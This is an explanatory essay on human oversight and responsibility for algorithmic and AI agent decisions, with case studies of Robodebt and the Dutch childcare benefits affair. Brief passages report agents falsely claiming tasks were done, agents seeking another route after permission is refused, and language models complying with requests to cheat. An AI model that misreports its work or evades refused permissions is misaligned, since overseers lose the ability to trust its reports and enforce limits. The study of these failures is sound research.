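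The drawback is that the arrangement depends on every handover. If a warning has to pass through four handovers and each independently works 90% of the time, it reaches the caseworker only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A second, independent and equally reliable route would raise this to about 88% but take more of everyone's time. Firms would also have to admit weaknesses in their products to one another, which they may be reluctant to do.

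Joint control is also harder to test. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of driving behaviour with questionnaires to evaluate how much meaningful control drivers have over partly automated cars. To evaluate joint control, researchers would also have to study what drivers, manufacturers and regulators tell one another.

It is probably best to share the knowledge but name one person who can suspend the system and must reply to the people it affects. She would need to recognise a warning and know whom to ask about it, but she would not need to know how every part works. She would not be to blame for the supplier's old records just because she had to reply. In an agency with a simple score and one supplier, she might be able to learn most of what matters herself. With a long chain of suppliers, she would depend on what they told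 her, so the agency's contracts with them might matter as much as her job description.

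## Does a person who reviews each decision control it?

A person who reviews each decision controls it only if she can tell when the system is wrong and can change the outcome. The housing agency's caseworker can refuse to confirm a stop, but experiments suggest that people in her position often accept bad advice and sometimes reject good advice for reasons of their own. Review seems to work better when the reviewer has information or options that the system lacks.

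### Automation bias and the loss of vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for information and weighing it oneself. It can lead a reviewer to miss a problem because the system did not alert her to it (an omission error), or to follow wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it (a commission error). Expertise does not fully protect against this bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

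Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that when a system performs well, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they can slip into what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". Suppose a system gets one output in 500 wrong and a reviewer checks 50 a day. She will see an error about once every ten working days, but she has to stay alert throughout to catch it. Baum and colleagues consider monitoring the hardest part of a supervisor's job to do well over time, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies.

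An inaccurate system can have the same effect if nobody tells the reviewers about its mistakes. About 86% of the tenants flagged by the housing agency's score are honest, but the caseworker may never learn what happened to the people whose payments she stopped, so the score could look almost perfect to her.

People do not always rely on a system more as they get used to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

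### Green's survey of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, or require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green found two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. The evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking these policies expect of them. As a result, the policies give a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and help agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability for the harm. If a caseworker confirms every stop, an agency may find it easier to defend a fraud score that it could not defend on its merits.

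His remedy is to make agencies show that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed kind of review is effective. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The housing agency could easily gather some of the evidence by mixing 50 files of tenants it knows to be honest into the caseworkers' normal work and counting how many the caseworkers recognize as honest.

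Green may be too pessimistic about human ability in general, since Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators did find a system's errors. But his remedy does not depend on that claim, because it only requires each agency to produce evidence about its own reviewers. Policy has not moved far toward requiring such evidence. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes keeping a human in the loop as the safeguard quickly becoming the default for AI in American government.

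### Experiments with biased advice

One of the largest experiments on human oversight comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

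Some professionals decided alone. Others received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants what kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make participants less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But this weak influence was enough to reverse gender discrimination. Without an AI, participants favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality.

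Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, and they overrode it partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality. Human review therefore left the AI's biases in place and added the reviewers' own. The warning may have failed because a reviewer can know that a system is biased without knowing which of its recommendations to reject.

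HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that found much greater reliance on biased advice. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and names and affiliations indicated the candidates' race. With neutral advice or none, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations.

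The equal credentials probably explain some of this difference. If four candidates are equally good, choosing any three is defensible, and nothing in the files contradicts the advice. The discrimination shows only in the totals, so someone who reviews one decision at a time may approve a long series of reasonable choices without noticing that they are unfair as a whole. This is a good reason to monitor the outcomes that people and AI produce together, as the Joint Research Centre's longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends.

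The two experiments also show why an agency cannot measure control by counting how often reviewers disagree with a system. Suppose the caseworker rejects a fifth of the 575 flags at random. She overrides the score 115 times, which looks like careful review, but about 99 of those tenants are honest and 16 are committing fraud, the same proportions as among all the flagged tenants. To find out whether she controls the decisions, the agency would have to compare how often she rejects wrong flags with how often she rejects correct ones.

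This comparison requires knowing which flags are wrong. An investigation can usually establish whether a tenant was entitled to her money, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the right answer is less clear in hiring. A developer may define fairness with a statistical measure, while European courts look at the context. If people disagree about which candidate should have got the job, it is hard to show that the AI led a recruiter to the wrong choice.

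### When review helps

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. It measured the gender fairness of recruiters' shortlists with a ratio, where higher means fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. When recruiters selected from the recommendations, the ratio rose to 0.791. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations and searched by hand did slightly better, at 0.813. The highest scores came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then did their own search.

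These recruiters could look for people the AI had not suggested, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could only choose between two applicants. This probably made the recruiters' review more useful, because they could add good candidates as well as reject bad suggestions. But if recruiters skipped the recommendations mainly for certain kinds of job, the kind of job may explain part of the difference between the groups.

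Another successful method divides decisions between the system and a person according to how certain the system is. Sterz and colleagues describe classifiers that propose a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the system decides; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people and system together were more accurate when the person could choose only from this set.

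Reviewers can also form an opinion before they see the output. A high risk score tends to draw attention to facts that support it. Making people think about a case first seems to reduce this effect, although they then accept the system less readily. For the housing agency, this would mean giving the caseworker time to read the tenant's file and hiding the score until she had read it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

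Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risks. They argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

1. **Causal power:** she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
2. **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
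3. **Self-control:** she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. A person may lose this ability through exhaustion, or because the work is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
4. **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce risks and gives suitable weight to other people's interests.

They define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so they summarise the account as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". A racist who oversees a university's admissions system and marks down people of colour may meet the first three conditions. He is then responsible for what happens, but his oversight is not effective because his intentions are not fitting.

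The housing caseworker probably means well, and her main problem is that she lacks epistemic access, the information she would need to detect mistakes. On this account, she is not an effective reviewer, and she is not responsible for the mistakes she could not detect. Excusing her seems right if the agency kept the information from her, but not if she had time to read the file and chose not to, because her ignorance would then be her own fault.

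Measures that help with one condition can make another worse. For example, if the agency required caseworkers to write a report each time they override the score, they might be more attentive, but a caseworker who is unsure how to justify an override may confirm a stop that she believes is wrong. Requiring caseworkers to explain a sample of their confirmations as well would reduce the pressure to confirm.

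Like the tracking condition, the four conditions do not specify how much is enough. An agency could exploit this by declaring that four minutes per file is enough, so it needs a way to test that claim.

### A time budget for the caseworker

Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are on a tight schedule and have many cases to review, as the Ford School (2025) at the University of Michigan reports. A simple calculation shows how such a schedule can prevent a reviewer from learning what she needs to know. Suppose a proper check of a flagged tenant takes 25 minutes:

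| Task | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the file | 5 |
| Compare the income records with recent payslips | 8 |
| Phone the tenant | 10 |
| Write down the decision and the reasons | 2 |

At four minutes each, the 575 flagged files take 2,300 minutes, or about one working week for one caseworker. At 25 minutes each, they take almost 240 hours, which is more than six weeks.

If she has only the week, she can check 92 files properly. Suppose she picks them at random, always recognises an honest tenant, and confirms the rest unread. She will save about 79 honest tenants, and about 416 others will wrongly lose their payments. More motivation or better training would not help much, because this calculation already assumes she makes no mistakes in the files she reads.

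The agency could employ more caseworkers, or raise the cut-off until the score flags only as many people as its caseworkers can check. A higher cut-off would miss more fraud, but that may be an acceptable trade-off. The director makes both choices, so she has far more control over the number of wrongful stops than the person who reviews each case.

### The moral crumple zone

If a newspaper reports on a wrongful stop, the caseworker may still get the blame because her name is on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, even a human operator who had little control over a failure absorbs the blame for it, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

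Elish developed the idea from the history of aviation and nuclear accidents. Such cases can show how blame shifts to an operator, but not how often this happens. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, tested how outside observers divide blame. Participants read about invented crashes that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control of the car. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less.

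So people do not automatically blame the nearest human. But the second result is bad for reviewers, because whenever a reviewer misses a system's error, an observer can say that both made a mistake. Adding a reviewer may therefore reduce the blame for the system's faults, even if it does not prevent them.

Reviewers may see this differently. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into difficulty ten times, and each time participants had up to seven seconds to choose from up to six actions or reject them all. An AI blocked some of the unsafe actions for some groups, so each group had six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last round every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

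Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. The effect was large, as the reported test result implies that the number of options explains about 35% of the variation in the ranked ratings. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. Participants with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation, which fits the usual conditions for blame. They could have refused that action, but refusing would not have saved the drone, and across all groups people refused in fewer than 2% of decisions.

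Participants with one option also made more accurate decisions than the others, but those with two did no better than those with six. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such a case, since the design that prevented most crashes left the human nothing to contribute. Although participants with one option felt less responsible, they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible than the other groups did.

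These were self-ratings after a simulation in which nobody could get hurt, and the participants were not trained operators. Still, together with Awad's results, the ratings suggest that reviewers without a real choice feel less responsible, but that the public may blame them anyway.

### Does delegation make people less honest?

People who give instructions to a machine may also feel less responsible for what it does. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether this leads them to cheat. Participants watched ten die rolls that only they could see and earned one US cent for each point they reported. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

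| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of asking for a lie. Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" has to recognise that she is asking for one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine.

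The figure for the dial may overstate how much the dial increases dishonesty. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would be honest about 14% of the time. However, the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, so the dial's design is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

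Delegating to a machine does not seem to be worse than delegating to a person when the instructions are in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote such instructions for both human and machine agents. They described about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines for more of it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* even found a benefit from delegation in a different game, where a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation probably depends on what is at stake and on how plainly people have to state what they want.

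When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, although they could earn more by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overwhelmingly complied. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it. Strongly worded bans on this particular kind of cheating worked best. All four models are old, so current ones may refuse more often.

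Human refusals matter for the design of oversight. A director who told her caseworkers to stop payments that tenants were entitled to would probably meet some resistance, because the caseworkers would have to do it themselves. If she instead gave a machine the goal of maximising savings, she would not have to give anyone an improper order. The caseworkers would see only a list of payments it proposed to stop, and each proposal might look ordinary.

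## How can people control AI agents whose steps they cannot review?

The housing agency's caseworkers see each payment before it stops, but an AI agent may act dozens of times an hour without first showing anyone what it plans to do. Baum and colleagues argue that approving every step defeats the purpose of delegating, while periodic checks may come after many small acts have added up to serious harm. They want people to exercise much of their control before the agent starts, by writing down what it is for, what it may do and when it must ask a person.

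### Harm that no single step reveals

The main example is a researcher whose agent handles her mail. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But it turns down students disproportionately often, because they tend to ask at short notice and compete with journalists and collaborators who have long-standing commitments. The researcher cares about supervising her students and would reject this pattern if she noticed it.

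Suppose the agent receives 40 requests, 10 of them from students, and declines 20, including 8 from students. It has declined 80% of the students' requests and 40% of the others. If the researcher reads five refusals at random, she will typically find two to students, each with a sensible explanation. Even reading all 20 would not help much unless she also compared the two rates, which she would think to do only if she already suspected a problem.

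The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has a good reason to see it, and then to several others. Each message may be defensible, but together they spread confidential work much further than she would accept. A weekly check would come too late, because she cannot take the copies back.

### How closely do people look?

Most of the evidence concerns coding agents, which write software and often ask permission before they run a command or open a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 programmers who use them. Of these, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among programmers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Code review can miss harmful actions because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.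 Only 20% of the programmers logged or audited their agents' actions.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make programmers more careful. Among those aware of a security incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The participants were volunteers who reported their own behavior, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

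Companies' usage data also suggest that users are careless about reviewing agents' actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission prompts switched off. Anthropic published the figure while promoting an automatic check as a safer alternative to prompts, so it had a reason to stress how badly prompts work. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, citing Anthropic's research, reports that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. It also reports that users approve 93% of prompts, but this figure is weaker evidence of carelessness because a careful person would also approve most requests if most were harmless.

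Less intervention does not always mean less control. Anthropic found that its staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

Approval prompts are part of the reason user review fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not the code in the script, which the user is also approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than what people want. A system that learns its user's wishes from past approvals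 could therefore get them wrong.

### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues call their alternative a *normative agenda*, a written statement of the conditions under which a person delegates work to an agent. It has four kinds of content, and the table shows what the researcher might write under each.

| Content | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and which aims come first | Keep my diary workable, but put students before journalists |
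| Limits of authority | Which actions, tools, data and people are in or out of bounds | Never send unpublished work outside the group |
| Considerations | What to weigh when no rule settles the case | Students often cannot plan far ahead |
| Triggers | When to stop and call a human | Ask me before declining the same student twice |

The agenda consists mainly of distal reasons, which are the plans and values behind many separate actions. An agent can respond perfectly to each message and still neglect those plans and values. It satisfies the tracking condition only if its behaviour changes when the agenda changes.

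Managers already delegate in a similar way when they set goals and later assess the results. But a new human assistant learns a lot from colleagues, and her manager can ask whether she understands why students matter. Baum and colleagues think neither learning from colleagues nor such questioning works reliably with an AI agent, so the researcher has to write down things she would never need to tell a human assistant.

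A user cannot write down everything for an agent, and a fixed list of rules would not be enough anyway. Suppose a rule allows the agent to decline unsolicited media requests. The rule should not apply if the journalist turns out to be the user's long-standing collaborator, and the agent is more likely to recognise this if it knows the reason for the rule.

A researcher's written agenda controls an AI agent only if some mechanism makes the agent act on it. Training can make the agent more responsive to reasons, and its software can restrict which tools it uses. A monitor outside the agent can also interrupt it or hand the task back to a person.

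### Specification, action and inspection

The researcher is unlikely to get the agenda right the first time, so Baum and colleagues propose a repeating cycle. In the *specification* phase, she drafts the agenda and perhaps tests it on simulated mail. In the *action* phase, the agent works by itself and calls her only when a trigger occurs. In the *inspection* phase, she compares the agent's actions with the agenda and with what she now realises she wanted.

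Suppose her first agenda required the agent only to protect her time and honour existing commitments. The agent followed it, and inspection shows that students lost out. She realises she had assumed students would take priority but had not put this in the agenda. She may also find a conflict she had not settled, such as a student needing urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. A neglected student may point out something else she overlooked. She then reserves two hours a week for students and adds a trigger for repeated refusals, and the agent starts the next week under the revised agenda.

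To let a person control an agent whose steps she cannot review, the software must be able to represent reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules, and it must apply her revisions before the agent's next round of actions. It must also produce a record that she can read and that shows patterns across many actions, which a million separate justifications would not do even if every one were correct.

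### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues use the cycle to work out who should answer when something goes wrong.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits something that the person's role requires | The researcher never mentions students | The researcher |
| Translation | The software cannot represent the agenda properly | It turns "students usually come first" into "students always come first" | The developer |
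| Compliance | The agent does not act on the agenda | It forwards a manuscript despite the ban | The developer |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the agent's actions with the agenda | The weekly record goes unread | The researcher, or the developer if the record is unreadable |

If nothing fails and a student still suffers, the researcher owes an explanation without being at fault, under the principle of strict moral answerability.

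The classification is useful because each failure needs a different repair, but the failures may be hard to tell apart. Suppose the agenda did mention students and the agent neglected them anyway. The researcher may say that the agent ignored her instruction, and the developer may say that the instruction was too vague. They could test this by making the instruction more precise and running the agent on the same week's mail. If the agent still neglects students, the fault is probably in the software. If it no longer neglects them, the source of the fault is less clear, because good software might have followed the original instruction correctly.

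Compliance failures can also make inspection unreliable. Baum and colleagues cite tests of working agents in which some reported completing a task they had not completed. The researcher should therefore check her calendar and sent mail directly, not just the agent's account of them.

### Does an agenda create an illusion of control?

An organisation could write an agenda and file the inspection reports without changing how its agents behave. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that their requirements make empty paperwork easier to recognise. For instance, an outsider can ask whether anyone compared the agent's behaviour with the reasons in the agenda, though this helps only if somebody does ask.

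Even people who set rules in good faith may control less than they think. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assistant's task. One group approved or refused each action. Another group reviewed only the actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the task. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

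The people who set rules beforehand blocked the fewest excessive actions, 40%, compared with 54% for the group with the AI model and 60% for the group that decided everything. Only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The people with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw. They still felt about as much in control as the others.

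It is not clear why they approved so many, but having set the rules may have made them less suspicious of whatever came through. The experiment also differs from what Baum and colleagues propose, because its categories were broad and participants could not inspect the results and revise their rules. Still, it reveals a weakness in the triggers. An agenda made up mostly of instructions to ask brings back step-by-step approval, and a tired or trusting person may approve what she meant to prevent.

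One solution is to ask for human approval only when an action needs it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes that software first block forbidden actions, then approve low-risk ones automatically, and send only the rest to a human. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Another method is to let the agent act freely inside a *sandbox*, an isolated area where it can do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this reduced permission prompts by 84%, but notes that the method works only if someone has set up the sandbox correctly.

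### Cases that nobody foresaw

An agenda cannot cover every situation, and Baum and colleagues rely on revising it to deal with the gaps. This works well when early mistakes do little lasting harm. A student who missed a meeting can have another next week, but revising the agenda cannot undo the leak of a manuscript. It seems sensible to begin with tight limits on irreversible actions and relax them as the agent's record improves.

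Agents may also get around specific bans in unexpected ways. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a user refuses permission, and that they can go beyond the task without violating any permission. An agent forbidden to attach the manuscript might paste its text into a message. A stated purpose, such as keeping unpublished work confidential, covers both routes if the agent responds to it. A technical block is more dependable but covers only the routes someone anticipated, so the researcher probably needs both the stated purpose and the block.

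Baum and colleagues suggest that today's agents do not meet their requirements for oversight in any demanding sense. They conclude that if high-risk uses need this kind of oversight and the software cannot support it, organisations should postpone those uses. This would have little effect on the use of agents to arrange meetings, but it would be a serious obstacle for a benefits agency that wanted to use one to stop payments.

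### When agents have different principals

Baum and colleagues designed their proposal for one *principal*, the person an agent acts for. When agents with different principals interact, the problem of many hands can return even if everyone has written a careful agenda.

Suppose the housing agency, a payroll company and a landlord each use an agent. On the day the tenant's rent is due, the agency's agent notices that her income looks irregular, suspends her payment and asks the payroll company's agent for her records. The agency's agent may suspend a payment for up to 21 days without asking a caseworker, because a suspension is easy to undo. To protect employees' privacy, the payroll agent waits for the tenant's consent and replies after 14 days. Her income is in order, so the agency pays. But the landlord's agent does not renew leases when rent is more than 10 days late, and it has already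 offered her flat to someone else.

Each agent followed its agenda, and each agenda looks reasonable on its own. If the three principals check their own records, they may find nothing to revise. The tenant can ask each of them for an explanation, but none can explain the whole sequence without the others' records. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) notes that one agent's output often becomes another's input, so errors can grow and become hard to trace. The tenant's problem, though, came from three delays and deadlines that did not fit together, so there was no error to trace.

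The example also shows a weakness in sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them. The agency could undo the suspension but not what the landlord's agent did in response. An action that one principal can reverse may have permanent effects once other agents react to it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest holding groups accountable when no single person can be. They point to *joint and several liability*, under which a court can hold several defendants liable together for a harm it cannot divide. This might let the tenant recover her costs without first proving how much each principal contributed. But it would be hard on a payroll company that had only protected her privacy, and it would not give her an explanation of what happened.

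To prevent such harm, the three principals could share their records and agree on when a person must step in. For example, they could bar any agent from ending a lease over late rent until a person has checked whether a benefit payment is under review. Somebody would have to bring the principals together, and the agency may not know that the landlord uses an agent. The agency could reduce the risk on its own by continuing to pay the rent while its agent waits for the records. This would cost some money when the fraud was real, but the tenant's home would no longer depend on how quickly another company's agent replied.

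## Who has been held responsible in actual cases?

Australia's Robodebt scheme resembled the invented housing agency in several ways. A government department used software to look for people who had received too much in benefits, and wrongly accused many whose incomes varied during the year. To compare this scandal with other cases, it helps to ask who contributed to the harm, who understood the system, and who was eventually held responsible.

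### How Robodebt produced false debts

The software divided a person's yearly earnings, taken from tax records, by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported while receiving benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services asked people who had reported less than the average to prove their reports were correct, and demanded money back if they did not.

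Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no earnings. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the whole year, so the scheme treats her as having failed to report A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work.

Before Robodebt, officials used averages only as a last resort, after looking for better evidence. When people did not respond, Robodebt applied averages without anyone first looking for evidence that might have shown the correct figure.

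Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, and that the scheme was linked to a number of suicides. The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful.

### Who understood Robodebt?

Human Services designed and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services had to advise whether it needed new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, took the proposal to a Cabinet committee in March 2015. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reviewed the scheme and concluded that it was lawful.

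Social Services had received legal advice in 2014 that this use of averages might be unlawful. In early 2015 Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he knew this was false and meant to mislead them. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, partly by leaving out the 2014 advice. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct.

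In both cases, someone deliberately withheld information from the people who needed it. Better procedures for sharing information would have helped only if they had made it difficult to withhold.

Deception explains only part of what happened. By late March 2015 the two officials Withnell had misled knew that the scheme involved averaging and had come to accept Human Services' view that this needed no new law. The anti-corruption commission also blames a rushed timetable and the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law". It thinks competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented Cabinet from approving the scheme without new legislation.

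Even an exhaustive inquiry could not settle who made some of the decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, heard 115 witnesses and obtained over 958,000 documents. It asked why the consultancy PwC, which Human Services had hired to review the scheme, never delivered its nearly finished final report. The Royal Commission inferred that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had stopped the report to protect the department's reputation and her own. The anti-corruption commission thought it more likely that Campbell's deputy, Malisa Golightly, had stopped it without her. No document that PwC produced recorded the decision, and the PwC partner who had probably been told of it could not remember being told. Golightly had died before the Royal Commission began and could not give her account.

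### Who answered for Robodebt?

The Australian government cancelled the debts, refunded the money and settled a class action in 2020. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first settlement, wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averages were an unreliable basis for debts. He thought it much harder to prove that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. Thompson does not accept negligent ignorance as an excuse, so on that view officials can be blamed for what they should have known. But many of the legal consequences that victims might have wanted for individuals required proof of what those people actually knew.

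The public service judged its staff by its code of conduct, which covers carelessness. Wong (2024, *Calls for ‘blinkered’ robodebt officials to face music*) reports that the Australian Public Service Commission found 97 breaches by 12 current and former officials. According to SBS News, the commission's taskforce concluded that no one person was wholly to blame and described a chain reaction of individual failures. Four officials who still worked in the public service received penalties such as fines and demotions.

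Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches. The commissioner could not punish them because they had left the public service, but ACOSS, a welfare advocacy group, reports that they must disclose the findings if they seek further government work. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary*, the Royal Commission referred for investigation only people who could still face a sanction for breaching the code, and the taskforce later examined former officials as well.

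The Royal Commission also referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which at first declined to investigate, partly because it did not expect to find significant new evidence (The Canberra Times, *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). It reconsidered after an inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it cleared four of the six, including Campbell and Morrison, of corruption.

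The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution either, because a criminal court could not use their most important admissions. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that witnesses before an anti-corruption commission cannot refuse to answer, and in return the law bars prosecutors from using their answers against them. This makes it easier to get an explanation from an official but harder to punish her, which is a reasonable exchange if victims mainly want to know what happened. But the NACC questioned the officials in private, so victims could only read its account of their answers. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the decision to hold the hearings in private.

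Morrison's case depended on how much a minister has to check. He was told in an early briefing that the scheme needed new legislation, but the final proposal stated that it did not. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why. The anti-corruption commission replied that the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his department's budget submission, and that ministers had to rely on officials to check such things. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the anti-corruption commission's view as clearing him of misleading Cabinet.

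Morrison's defence is similar to that of the housing agency's hurried caseworker, but it is weaker because a minister has more power to ask for time or commission advice. The anti-corruption commission had to decide only whether he was dishonest or abused his office, and it points out that serious maladministration is often not corruption. It did not accept that he should have noticed the problem, but someone who thinks ministers ought to question such changes could still blame him without accusing him of dishonesty.

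### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or as grossly negligent in claiming childcare benefits. It made many of them repay a whole year's benefits or more because of small mistakes, such as a missing signature. For part of this period, a computer model gave applications risk scores, which could be higher for applicants without Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but could not see why the model had selected them.

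The model helped determine which parents came under suspicion, but how much they lost depended on a strict reading of the law that required full repayment. Parents whom officials picked out by hand could be ruined in the same way. Removing the model would therefore have made the selection fairer but left the penalties just as harsh.

In December 2020 a parliamentary committee criticised almost everyone involved, including ministers, the tax authority, the judges who had upheld the strict rule, and parliament, which had passed the law. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, had warned in 2017 that it was treating a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her advice.

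The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits affair in January 2021. This is a less clear case of leaders accepting responsibility than it looks, because the prime minister, Mark Rutte, led his party to victory in an election two months later and returned to office. Lodewijk Asscher, who had been social affairs minister during part of the affair, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. The resignations did not establish what either man should have done differently, and the parliamentary inquiry was much more useful for that.

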